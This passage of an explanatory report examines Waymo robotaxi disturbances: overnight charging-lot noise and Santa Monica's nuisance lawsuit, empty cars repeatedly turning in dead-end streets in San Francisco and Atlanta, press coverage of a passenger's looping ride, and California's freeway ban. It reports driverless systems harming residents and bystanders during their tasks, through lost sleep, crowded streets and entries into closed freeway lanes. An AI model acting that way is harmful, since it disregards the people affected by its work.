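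The neighbours also complained about flashing headlights and tail lights, which one compared to a "mini-Las Vegas". In a sworn declaration reported in ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026), Victoria Benchuk said the beeping, motors and voices woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week, and that he had slept better before the nearby lot opened. Paula Achter, who works from home, said she had moved to another part of her apartment to do her job. She also thought the cars had driven away the birds she used to hear in the morning.

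### Who chose the beep

KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, reported that government regulations require the cars to beep when they reverse. The law requires a sound, but it doesn't have to be a beep.

The rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 141, which NHTSA wrote after Congress passed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act in 2010. Electric cars are so quiet at low speed that pedestrians, especially blind people, may not hear them coming. The standard requires electric and hybrid cars to make a warning sound when reversing and when driving forwards at up to about 19 miles an hour. It sets minimum sound levels at various pitches. A continuous hum can meet them as well as a beep can, so some of the humming in the alleys may also be a legally required warning.

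Somebody therefore chose to make the cars beep, but it is unclear whether that was Jaguar, which built them, or Waymo. Waymo senior director Bill Hansen wrote to the city that the company had needed months of work with vehicle suppliers and federal regulators to reduce the beeping, which suggests the sound was at least partly built into the car. Waymo also couldn't simply turn it down, because the standard generally forbids companies under NHTSA's authority from altering the equipment that makes the required sound, except for repairs.

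The standard has no general exception for private parking lots. Waymo has not disclosed what the regulators agreed to. The quieter sound may still meet the legal minimum, or the regulators may have accepted a sound below that minimum inside a closed depot.

### Quieter cars, but only inside the lots

Waymo changed its cars' reversing sound in July 2025, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo operations persist despite Nov. 26 deadline to end overnight work*. The change applied only to cars driving themselves inside the company's secured depots, the paper reported in *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots*. The cars kept their normal beep on public streets.

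In its lawsuit, Waymo said it had cut the beeping noise by more than 90%. How much quieter that is depends on what the company measured. A 90% cut in sound power is a 10-decibel reduction, which most people hear as roughly half as loud, while the same cut in sound pressure is 20 decibels, or roughly a quarter as loud. Waymo may also have counted a reduction in the number of beeps.

The evidence on whether this helped is mixed. Waymo says the city acknowledged in September that noise complaints had "subsided". But in its November letter, the city wrote that neighbours were still reporting long runs of beeps. It had received more than 40 complaints that year, over half of them since August, from at least 15 residents. Complaints may have fallen after the change and risen again in the autumn. They are also a poor measure of noise, because a few determined neighbours can file many and others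 may give up complaining.

The neighbours may also have heard cars outside the lots, where the quieter setting didn't apply. On the night of 2 November 2025, dozens of Waymo cars queued along the full length of 12th Court alley and into the lot at 1222 Broadway. Attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. Any car that reversed in the alley would presumably have beeped at full volume. Waymo's first repair in San Francisco similarly left cars honking in the street outside the depot.

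Waymo also tried to reduce the traffic. From mid-March to mid-April 2025, it closed the lot at 1222 Broadway overnight and kept its cars out of the alley. It later halved the time cars spent at the sites, used less charging capacity than its permits allowed, and limited how many cars could move at once. Shorter stays could have made the noise worse, because halving them doubles the number of cars that park and leave if another car takes each space as soon as it is free. The limits on capacity and movement may have prevented this.

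The company also planted bamboo and cypress trees around the lots and bought quieter equipment. Hansen proposed solid walls, awnings and a second entrance, all of which needed the city's approval. A second entrance might have let cars drive in on one side and out on the other, so that they queued and reversed less. On 15 December, Waymo released a software update meant to turn off the cars' lights during charging and cut the number of long waits by more than half.

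Each side accused the other of refusing reasonable fixes. In a statement published in Fox LA's *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a ‘public nuisance’*, the city said Waymo had rejected changes that would have helped without shutting down the service. The city had sent Waymo ten demands on 10 December, including that only one car enter or leave at a time and that no cars queue in nearby alleys. Waymo told ABC7 that the city would not authorise simple improvements and was objecting to the use of an alley that the city's own transport department had asked Waymo to use.

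### A nuisance without a noise violation

City staff measured the sound at the site and found that it did not break the noise ordinance, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities*. The city argued that the lots were still a public nuisance, which roughly means that they unreasonably interfered with the neighbourhood's comfort or health. Its lawyers pointed to how long the noise lasted, how late it was, how quiet the area otherwise was at night, and the dozens of homes within 100 feet. A decibel limit can miss much of this, because a beep that bothers nobody at noon can wake people at 3 a.m., and beeps become more annoying with repetition even if they get no louder.

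On 18 November 2025, the city council voted 6–0 to demand an end to overnight operations. The next day, the city sent a letter giving the companies until 26 November to stop operating between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept the lots open and sued the city on 17 December. The city filed its own suit a week later.

Waymo relied on its permits and on a state law that limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging. The city had already rejected a similar argument based on AB 970, a state law that speeds up charging permits, saying the law didn't cover how a company runs a charging station after building it. The city's argument seems stronger, since permission to charge cars all night doesn't obviously cover noise that wakes the neighbours.

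Waymo also blamed residents for some of the disruption. Neighbours had put traffic cones in the alleys and stood or parked in front of the lots so that cars backed up behind one another, which they called "stacking the Waymos". The company attributed about 15% of the reported congestion to one resident, which, even if right, leaves most of it unexplained.

On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips granted a preliminary injunction that barred Waymo, until trial, from operating the two lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. He found that the city had a reasonable probability of proving the lots were a nuisance, but he did not make a final ruling on that question. The Los Angeles Times reported that he rejected Waymo's arguments about the permits and the decibel limit, as well as its claim that the residents were the real nuisance.

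Phillips also had to compare the harm to each side. Waymo said it could not offer overnight rides in Santa Monica, but he found no competent evidence of this because Waymo could use cars charged during the day. Waymo had also argued that overnight rides were a very small share of the total, which made it easier to believe that a few reserved cars would be enough. Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* quotes Phillips as writing that the efforts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic had not been successful enough to eliminate the nuisance.

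Closing the lots overnight dealt with every noise at once, so nobody had to work out which one was waking people. Residents said they quickly noticed an improvement, according to *Waymovi samovozeči avtomobili preglasni, da bi se smeli polniti ponoči*, a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor. This account is second-hand, but it would be surprising if the closure had made no difference.

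MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reported that Phillips refused to suspend his injunction while Waymo appealed. On 14 August, 18 days after the injunction, the California Court of Appeal temporarily suspended it. The court acted before receiving the city's response, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge* (2026). Waymo then went back to running the lots around the clock, according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026).

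In September, the appeal court extended the suspension of the injunction until it decides the appeal. Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, wrote that the court had "overturned" the injunction, but the order he quotes only suspends it. Under that order, the latest reported ruling in the case, Waymo can use the lots all night while the appeal continues. Whether the lots are a public nuisance is still to be decided at trial.

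### Rules for where the cars sleep

The honking in San Francisco stopped about three weeks after the cars arrived, but the Santa Monica lots could still operate overnight almost two years after Waymo began using them. The law on warning sounds explains part of the difference, but even if the cars had reversed silently, the noise from traffic, manhole covers and conversations would have remained. Fixing that means changing how many cars use a lot, when they use it, or where it is.

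California state agencies oversee robotaxi services, so a city has little say over how the cars drive, though it has more control over how companies use land. Santa Monica has adopted rules for fleet charging near homes, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Culver City Eyes Regulations as Autonomous Vehicle Fleets Expand* (2026) reported that neighbouring Culver City is considering zoning rules for depots that serve three or more driverless vehicles.

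San Diego's council voted unanimously on 14 September 2026 to ask state officials for more power over driverless cars. In the same resolution, it asked that charging centres be kept away from homes and schools, according to Infobae's *Vecinos de San Diego acusan a los robotaxis de Waymo de acaparar* (2026). The request doesn't itself stop Waymo from opening a depot beside an apartment building.

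## Empty cars turning round in dead-end streets

In San Francisco in 2021 and in Atlanta in 2026, Waymo cars kept driving into a dead-end street, turning round and leaving. Residents counted dozens of these visits and were bothered by how many there were. Zoning rules for depots don't cover robotaxis that gather on ordinary streets.

### 15th Avenue, San Francisco

In San Francisco's Richmond District, 15th Avenue crosses Lake Street and ends a block later at a gate to the Presidio, a large park. On 12 October 2021, the local station KPIX reported that Waymo cars kept driving to the gate and making multi-point turns there, according to SFist (2021).

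Resident Jennifer King said as many as 50 cars came on some days. She also said they came "literally every five minutes", according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. At that rate, 50 cars would arrive in about four hours, so she may have been describing the busiest part of the day. KPIX filmed two Waymo cars trying to turn round at the same time.

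Waymo was still testing these cars in San Francisco with a human driver in each one, ready to take over. The neighbours had asked the drivers what was going on, but King said the drivers "don't have much to say other than the car is programmed".

Waymo blamed a restriction on Lake Street, one of the residential streets where San Francisco had limited through traffic early in the pandemic so that people could walk and cycle. The city called these Slow Streets. *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street* (Crowe, 2021) describes barriers on Lake on both sides of 15th Avenue. A car that had driven north past California Street, one block before Lake, could therefore leave only by turning round. Waymo said its cars were "obeying the same road rules that any car is required to follow", and denied that they were confused or had a mapping problem.

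This explains why the cars turned round, but not why so many were there. A human driver who knew about the barriers and had no business on the block would have turned off at California Street. Vice suspected that the cars were trying to reach Park Presidio Boulevard, a block and a half to the east, and detected too late that they couldn't use Lake. Waymo spokesperson Nick Smith told Vice this was wrong. He said Waymo had earlier chosen the street as one it "wanted to drive and learn from", and that without the Slow Street the cars would have driven straight through.

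Smith's account fits the dates. Waymo announced a large expansion of its San Francisco service on 24 August, seven weeks before the broadcast, and another neighbour, Andrea Lewin, said the cars had been coming for six to eight weeks. But Smith's account doesn't explain why nobody at Waymo took the street off the list. The software may have learned something about dead ends from the first few visits, but presumably very little from the fiftieth visit of the day.

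Smith also said that trips to the street had increased only because testing had increased across the city, and that the street's share of trips in the neighbourhood had not grown. That may be true, but residents hear more cars when total trips rise, even if their street's share stays the same. A street that gets 1% of all trips has 5 visits a day when the fleet makes 500 daily trips and 50 when it makes 5,000.

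### Battleview Drive, Atlanta

Waymo opened its Atlanta service in June 2025 with dozens of cars, which people hail through Uber, according to Axios' *Self-driving Waymos for Uber users arrive in Atlanta* (2025). Battleview Drive is a dead-end street in Buckhead, in the north-west of the city. Residents told the local station WSB-TV that they had first seen driverless cars there about two months before its report, but that large groups had come only in the previous couple of weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also published the report, as *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026), dated 15 May, so the large groups probably began coming around the start of that month.

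One neighbour said that "50 cars" had come through between 6 and 7 a.m. the day before. A separate video showed 13 cars in ten minutes, according to Artvoice. The neighbour's count averages one car every 72 seconds and the video's one every 46, so both could be right if the cars came in bunches.

Neither figure shows how many different cars there were. Artvoice also quotes a resident who saw three or four cars at a time and said, "They do the same loop." Four cars could make 50 visits in an hour if each returned about every five minutes. That would resemble the circling in Scottsdale more than 50 cars visiting once each would. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes videos of more than a dozen cars, which suggests that many were involved. However, no report mentions anyone checking number plates.

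One Battleview resident said the cars were in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area", and Artvoice names nearby Fernleaf Circle as another affected street. Jalopnik's *Endless Stream Of Empty Waymos Terrorizing Suburban Atlanta Neighborhood* reports that they also drove into Glenridge Woods Townhomes, a private development, where the problem was milder. Parents worried about children waiting for the school bus, and one neighbour reported near misses with her cat and with a dog on a leash.

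Residents complained to Waymo and said they got no response. They also contacted their council member and the state transportation department. Then one resident put a child-safety sign in the street, a yellow plastic figure of a child marked "slow". WSB-TV reported that the sign kept every Waymo out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in the street "trying to figure out how to turn around".

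The sign probably made turning harder. The round end of a cul-de-sac is often wide enough for a car to drive around without reversing. With the sign in the way, the cars would have had to turn in the narrower part of the street while more Waymos arrived behind them. None of the reports describes how the eight got out. In a similar jam in December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked one another at a dead end in San Francisco's North Beach. Two touched, and a Waymo employee had to come and clear the scene, Carscoops reported.

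Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It told FOX 5 Atlanta that it had done so with its "fleet partner", which it did not name. FOX 5 Atlanta also reported that Waymo had apologised, but the statement the station published contains no apology. Waymo did not say what the behaviour was or how many cars it affected. For its article *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs*, Straight Arrow asked why the cars had gathered in the cul-de-sacs, but the statement it received did not answer the question.

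### How repositioning can crowd a street

The most likely reason is that the cars were repositioning between rides, although Waymo has not confirmed this. The company told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since cars circling between 6 and 7 a.m. may have been getting into place for the morning commute.

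But the cars on Battleview Drive didn't wait. If Waymo or its partner had sent them there to park, at least the first few should have stayed. Perhaps the cul-de-sac was only a convenient place to turn round, or the cars were looking for a parking space nearby and found none.

Passengers spread the cars out because they live and work in different places, but repositioning empty cars can bunch them together. If many empty cars use the same software and map, and nearly the same forecast of demand, the best place for one car to wait or turn is also the best for every other car nearby. Human taxi drivers have different habits, and a driver who finds five taxis already waiting on a corner may try another corner.

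Congestion limits this kind of crowding on a main road, because when too many cars take it, traffic slows and route planners start sending cars another way. Traffic in a cul-de-sac may never slow down. If each car leaves before the next one arrives, the travel time stays the same however many come. A planner that counts only travel time, and not noise or the risk to pets, would keep sending cars there.

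Suppose 50 empty cars an hour need to turn round, and each can choose among three places. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Turning place | Time per car | Cars per hour if each takes the fastest | Cars per hour with a crowding penalty | Cars per hour with the cul-de-sac off limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cul-de-sac | 60 seconds | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| Car park | 80 seconds | 0 | 17 | 50 |
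| Roundabout | 100 seconds | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The crowding penalty adds 3 seconds to a place for every car that has already turned there that hour. This adds only about 15 seconds of driving per car, but the people on the cul-de-sac still get a car roughly every two and a half minutes. A much larger penalty would spread the cars more evenly, but with only three places to turn, each would still get about 17 an hour.

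Barring empty cars from the cul-de-sac solves the residents' problem but sends all 50 cars to the car park. This is fine if the car park belongs to a supermarket that hasn't opened yet, but if people are sleeping above it, the cars could wake them.

Waymo has not published how destinations are selected for its empty cars. Each car's own software may select one, or a central system may assign them. If Waymo or its partner used a central system, it apparently either didn't count the cars it sent to each street, which would have been easy, or had no limit low enough. Given the reference to a fleet partner, the fault may have been partly in the instructions about where to send the cars, not only in Waymo's driving software. The partner could be Uber or a company that looks after the cars.

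The website ClubAlfa places Battleview Drive near the northern boundary of the service area and suggests that the boundary may also have played a role. A car near the boundary has fewer streets it can use and may have to turn back. The location is plausible, since Axios described the original service area as running from Buckhead to Capitol View, and Waymo's *Where you can go* includes Buckhead on its map of the Atlanta area. But ClubAlfa gave no evidence that the boundary mattered, and a boundary alone wouldn't explain why the large groups came only in May and mostly before 7 a.m. Something else must have changed, perhaps the software, the boundary itself or where the cars parked overnight.

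### Why a loop detector would miss it

Johns's car kept failing to leave a parking lot, but nearly every car on 15th Avenue and Battleview Drive drove in, turned round and drove out as planned. If Waymo's engineers had looked at any one of these trips, they would have found a short detour and a legal turn.

This problem is hard for a single car to detect. Software that counts how often a car passes the same spot would catch eight laps of a parking lot, but if 50 different cars each enter a cul-de-sac once, every car's count is one. The penalty in Abrams and Dupre's patent wouldn't help either, because it applies only after a car has failed to change lanes.

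Waymo would have to count visits by street across its whole fleet. Residents of Battleview Drive were counting the cars on their street themselves. Waymo could, for example, flag any dead end that more than five empty cars enter in an hour without picking anyone up. It tracks where its cars are, so this shouldn't be technically difficult.

Deborah Childers, who lives at Glenridge Woods, told reporters she wanted the cars to come only when someone called them, "like an Uber". This is a good rule for dead-end streets, because they lead nowhere else and an empty car would lose only a place to turn or wait. A Battleview neighbour wanted empty cars to stay on main roads. That stricter rule would cost Waymo more, because cars that can't wait near likely passengers have to drive further to each pickup.

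### Westchester and later cases

A few weeks after the Atlanta reports, people in the Westchester neighbourhood of Los Angeles complained about empty Waymo cars that, unlike those in Atlanta, stayed. Chuck Hudson said the cars had begun parking outside his house in May, between six and a dozen times a day and sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alarms in his bedroom. His security camera filmed several Waymos competing for the same space, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). One would expect this if several cars had independently picked the same cheap place to wait.

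Waymo told the station that its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster, and that studies show this cuts empty driving. This is reasonable, since a parked car makes less noise and traffic than a moving one. But parking was already scarce in Westchester because travellers leave their cars there to avoid paying at the airport. City councilmember Traci Park said Waymo was also breaking city rules. Stephanie Herrera, a resident, said the cars were usually "in and out".

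Park said Waymo had agreed to stop parking its waiting cars in Westchester. But later that summer, Hudson said the cars were now parking a few blocks away, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*. This resembles the last column of the table, in which closing one place sends every car to the next cheapest one. FOX 11 also reported that dozens of Waymos had blocked traffic downtown early one Saturday, apparently while trying to return to their charging site.

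There are no reports of the cars returning to Battleview Drive in large numbers after May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reviewed the company's problems on 28 November and still used the Atlanta case as its example of cars "swarming suburbs". *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, InsideEVs) noted that Waymo had suspended freeway driving that month, which left its fleet mainly on local roads. That may send more empty cars through residential streets. InsideEVs has also reported that Waymo's partnership with Uber is ending, so the arrangements for Atlanta's empty cars may change again.

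## Why small failures drew wide attention

The stories of the honking and circling cars travelled round the world at very different speeds.

### How the stories spread

The roundabout clip reached the press fastest. Greggertruck posted it on 11 December 2024, and TechCrunch had a reply from Waymo by the next day. The trade site electrive also covered it on 16 December and mentioned the woman who had livestreamed honking Waymos that summer.

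Johns's video took much longer to draw attention. He posted it on LinkedIn in mid-December, and the press mostly ignored it for about three weeks. The Los Angeles Times reported on it on Sunday 5 January 2025, and Johns spoke to CNN the next day. Good Morning America showed it on national television on Tuesday 7 January, in *Passenger records himself stuck in Waymo car driving in circles* (2025).

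By then the story had also spread abroad. *AI-Driven Taxi Malfunctions, Traps Passenger in Los Angeles* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists five Greek news reports from 7 January and nine in Arabic from 16 to 18 January. A Malaysian car site carried *Tech worker says his self-driving Waymo kept going round in circles* (2025), a report by the German news agency DPA.

Davis reported in *Is This Car Hacked?* that the video had "more than two million views and interactions", a looser measure than views alone. She did not say how many came before the press took an interest, so it is unclear whether the video's popularity led to the press coverage or resulted from it.

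Jason Torchinsky, writing for The Autopian, wasn't sure why the video suddenly drew attention. The Los Angeles Times cited a CBS report, and Torque News quoted a CBS report that compared the ride to Disneyland and wrongly dated it to "last week". Davis gave the same date. So the January stories probably relied heavily on CBS, with one outlet picking up the story from another.

Los Angeles newsrooms also had reasons to want a Waymo story. The company had opened its service there that autumn, and on 2 January a man had allegedly tried to hijack one of its cars downtown. Johns, who was from the area, gave several interviews, and a public relations firm answered Ars Technica's questions for him. The roundabout clip had no such witness, which may be why interest in it faded sooner.

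NBC Bay Area reported the honking on 10 August 2024, about two weeks after the cars arrived, and Good Morning America covered it four days later. Tung's livestream still had thousands of viewers a day more than three weeks after the honking stopped, according to The Star.

### What the coverage got wrong

Johns wrote on LinkedIn that he had missed his flight, and the Los Angeles Times repeated the claim. In a correction published on the morning of 6 January, the newspaper said he had nearly missed it. It also withdrew a headline that said he was heading to Los Angeles International Airport, because he was in Arizona.

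The correction spread less widely than the mistake. Two days later, DPA reported that Johns had said on LinkedIn that he missed his flight. His original post did say this, but the information was out of date. In the OECD entry, the summaries of seven of the nine Arabic reports give a missed flight as the harm. Those summaries may contain errors, but some of the headlines also say the car deprived its passenger of his trip. The Saudi site Sabq correctly said in its headline that the man almost missed his flight.

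In *Trapped By Waymo On Way To The Airport*, Leff noted that reports conflicted on whether Johns caught his flight, and left the question open. One of his readers, apparently citing ABC15's interview with Johns, commented that Johns caught the plane because it was delayed. This is second-hand, but if it's right, Johns came closer to missing his flight than Waymo's five-minute figure suggests.

The reported location also varied. On the same day, two Greek sites reported that the car was in Phoenix and a third that it was in Los Angeles. The OECD entry has Los Angeles in its title and gives the passenger's name as "Mike Jones". Its summary is AI-generated, and nobody seems to have checked it against the better reports it lists.

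"Trapped" is harder to judge. Bacon used the word for CNN, as did Davis and Tangermann in *Mr. Waymo's Wild Ride*. Torchinsky objected that Johns was never really trapped, because he could have pressed "Pull over" and the car did stop. One of his readers replied that Johns was trapped until it stopped. That seems right, since Johns didn't know about the button and getting out of a moving car is dangerous. But "trapped" in a headline suggests locked doors or a rescue, and there was neither.

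Torque News went further and described Johns as "unable to unlatch his seat belt". In the video, he says he has his seat belt on and can't get out of the car. Someone seems to have combined the two statements into a report of a fault the car did not have.

### Why these failures and not others

There are several plausible reasons for the attention. Somebody filmed the cars, the videos were funny, anyone could understand what was wrong, there was no driver to blame, and Waymo explained little. Comparing the cases is a crude way to test these:

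| Case | Video | People in the car | Did Waymo give a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15th Avenue, San Francisco, 2021 | Yes | Test driver | Yes, a restricted street |
| Honking, San Francisco, 2024 | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Roundabout, 2024 | Yes | Nobody | No |
| Johns's ride, 2024 | Yes | Passenger | No |
| Battleview Drive, Atlanta, 2026 | Yes | Nobody | No |

All five known cases have video, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because an unfilmed loop probably would never have become known. Johns's video did not make the news in December, so video alone was not enough to draw wide attention.

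Two incidents in November 2026 make a fairer comparison because they happened a day apart. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. On 6 November, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety reported that video of the second incident circulated widely on social media, and mentioned no such video of the first. The widely shared video therefore didn't show the California regulator's main concern, which was the construction zones.

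The failures drew attention partly because they were funny. The technology writer James Vincent called the honking lot "a perfect image of tech serving its own prerogatives rather than humanity's", in a post quoted in Ars Technica's *Self-driving Waymo cars keep SF residents awake all night* (2024). Futurism joked that the car in the roundabout had a serious case of ennui, and Tangermann labeled Johns's ride "Do or Donut".

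People could make jokes like these only because nobody was hurt, so the harmlessness of the failures may have helped them spread. But Johns's ride was also reported as a horror story. The Greek site iefimerida used the word "terror", and Lake wrote in Fortune of a robotaxi "going rogue" and a rider living the reader's worst nightmare. Editors could present Johns's video as either funny or frightening, so it suited more outlets than the roundabout clip did.

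It also helped that the fault was obvious. Anyone who has left a car park can see within seconds that the car isn't doing what it should. The traffic-break video needed more explanation. Hogan had to tell readers what a rolling road block was, and admitted that his first one had confused him. The video still spread, perhaps because a car trying to pass the police looks wrong even to someone who doesn't know the manoeuvre.

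Small failures drew wide attention partly because nobody on the spot could change what the cars did. If a taxi driver circled a car park, the passenger would tell him to stop, and that would usually be the end of it. Waymo's neighbours in San Francisco had no driver to ask, so they went to the company and then to television reporters. The cars on 15th Avenue did have test drivers, but they were little help to the residents, and those cars made the news too.

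Waymo's silence better explains why the coverage lasted than why it began. Reports on the honking continued even after the company explained it, because the cars kept honking. The lack of an explanation for the circling was newsworthy in its own right.

### Judging machines more harshly

Leff remarked that self-driving failures are newsworthy, while "human driving fails daily". Experimental evidence suggests that people hold mistakes against a machine more than against a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

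Those experiments were about forecasting, such as predicting how well business students would do, and people with a bonus at stake may react differently from people scrolling through videos. Novelty is a simpler explanation for the headlines. Driverless cars were still unfamiliar in most of the world in 2024, including Greece.

The attention had no clear effect on public opinion. Lake cited a poll by JW Surety Bonds in which 25% of Americans preferred a robotaxi to a traditional ride-hailing car. The firm, which does not specialise in public opinion, released the poll on 6 January 2025, just as Johns's story broke, so the answers can hardly reflect that story. The American motoring organisation AAA has asked a similar question over several years. In early 2025 it reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year before, while about six in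 ten were afraid to ride in one. Trust rose even though the honking and the roundabout video came between those two surveys, but it might have risen faster without them.

### Two loops in 150,000 trips

Only one of the two publicised loops happened on a paid ride, because the car in the roundabout was empty. It was the only known case among about 150,000 paid rides that week, or 0.0007%.

The true rate could be far higher, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many loops went unreported. If one ride in 150,000 still looped today, half a million rides a week would produce about three cases a week, or more than 170 a year. The press has reported far fewer. Waymo's updates may have worked, or reporters may no longer consider a circling robotaxi newsworthy.

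Because Waymo's fleet is growing, headlines are a poor guide to how well its cars drive. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) linked the glitches to the company's spread to 15 US cities, where its cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. More cars in more places will produce more odd incidents even if each car improves. Similarly, accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the number per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

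### Overblown, or a warning

Torchinsky accepted that Johns's car was badly confused but thought the coverage blew the incident out of proportion. Johns lost five minutes, caught his plane and needed nobody to get him out. Torchinsky argued, in effect, that calling this a man trapped in a car gone haywire left no stronger words for the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman underneath it. He feared that readers alarmed over nothing would pay less attention when something serious happened.

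The comments under his article give him some support. One reader doubted that Johns had a flight to catch. Another found it suspicious that he filmed instead of stopping the car, and a third dismissed the whole thing as "drama for clicks". Waymo had confirmed the loop and the delay, so these readers doubted a real fault, apparently because the coverage had oversold it. They are a small group of car enthusiasts who chose to comment, but they reacted in the way he was worried about.

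Scaring people away from robotaxis can also do harm, since the cars may be safer than their own. Waymo's own figure, reported in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, is 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that's even roughly right, a passenger who gives up robotaxis after five dizzying minutes and drives instead is accepting a higher risk of serious injury to avoid a minor discomfort. Johns wrote that he would go back to Lyft or Uber.

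The opposing view is that five wasted minutes can expose, without harming anyone, a problem that would matter much more on another day. Cummings wanted passengers to have an emergency stop. Johns didn't know how to stop his car, and he would have been in the same position if it had been on fire.

The incident is harder to dismiss because people outside the company don't know what caused it. A wrong entry in the map of one parking lot would be a small problem, but a planner that can't detect its own failed attempts would be a larger one, because it could affect any car in the fleet. Without knowing which it was, the public can't tell how worried to be.

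The incidents also raised the question of consent. Johns told Lake that he had taken part in "an experiment" in which Waymo fixes its bugs at the customer's expense. He had ordered the ride, and Waymo refunded it, but the neighbours at Second and Harrison had not ordered rides when the company tried out a horn feature under their windows at 4 a.m.

Some people expect more of self-driving cars than of human drivers. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that the cars "need to be held to a higher standard". A reader of Leff's blog argued that because you can't put a chipset in jail, quality will slip unless people hold the developers to a very high standard.

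Torchinsky and Cummings disagree less than they appear to. Torchinsky mostly objects to words such as "trapped", while Cummings mostly argues about how the car should be built. Neither would have much to object to in an accurate story, which would have reported that a car circled for about five minutes, the agent couldn't steer it, the passenger didn't know how to stop it, and Waymo gave no cause.

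The evidence is against Torchinsky's view that small stories drown out big ones. Lake's article on the loop described a car going rogue, but it also covered the recall of 672 cars after one hit a pole, the recall over the towed truck and the federal investigation. The story of a dizzy passenger brought those facts to people who would never have opened a recall report. Serious failures have also drawn wide attention on their own. A video of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta went viral in 2025, according to CBS News.

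### What the attention achieved

In San Francisco, Waymo responded to residents' complaints about the honking only after NBC asked about them, according to Ars Technica. Nine days after NBC's report, a Waymo director apologised on Tung's livestream. Waymo faced no comparable pressure over the loops, for which Johns got a refund and a voicemail.

The episodes also entered the records that researchers use to study AI failures. The honking is Incident 794 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and the entry includes the Ars Technica article. The OECD's database also lists the honking, under the title *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco*, and classifies it as an "AI incident", meaning that harm occurred, because of the lost sleep.

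These entries repeat what the press wrote, including its mistakes, and don't add a cause, a software version or a count of affected cars. Their labels are also inconsistent. The OECD entry on Johns's ride is labelled an incident, but one Greek report listed under it is labelled a "hazard", a lower category, on the grounds that nobody was harmed. Another report of the same five minutes is labelled an incident. A count of incidents in this database would therefore depend partly on how each article was worded.

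Formal action, by contrast, concerned freeway driving. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the three cars in the construction zone and the one that tried to pass the highway patrol. Eight days later, Waymo filed a recall covering about 4,500 vehicles. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 of its cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. It dates three of those entries to 9 November, four days after the construction-zone incident that the DMV cited, so either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong.

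Regulators left the honking and the loops alone because they were less likely to lead to harm than the freeway incidents, which also caused no injuries and, according to Waymo, no collisions. A car that enters a closed lane may encounter a road worker on foot, while a car circling a parking lot will most likely keep circling. The freeway fault had also come back. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and repairs that Waymo had made after similar incidents in May.

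It is hard to tell how much publicity contributed to the ban. The traffic-break video was circulating the same week the DMV acted, and the department cited that incident. But it based its finding of a hazard on repeated entries into construction zones, which it would have known about without any video.

Unlike a viral clip, the ban also gave the state leverage over Waymo. The company has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the cars have to stay off California's freeways until the department has reviewed the evidence.

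## Rules followed too literally, or ordinary faults

Journalists described the honking and the circling in much the same words. Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* called the honking "just an error", then explained that the software "mandates a honk" when another car gets too close. The horns sounded because the software triggered them, not because a part was broken. The OECD entry on Johns's ride calls the loop a malfunction, although Waymo has published no cause.

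### Four kinds of failure

In a malfunction, the software does not do what its designers specified. Suppose Waymo's engineers had specified that a car should give up on an exit after missing it three times, but a bug reset the count on every lap. The car would circle until someone corrected the code.

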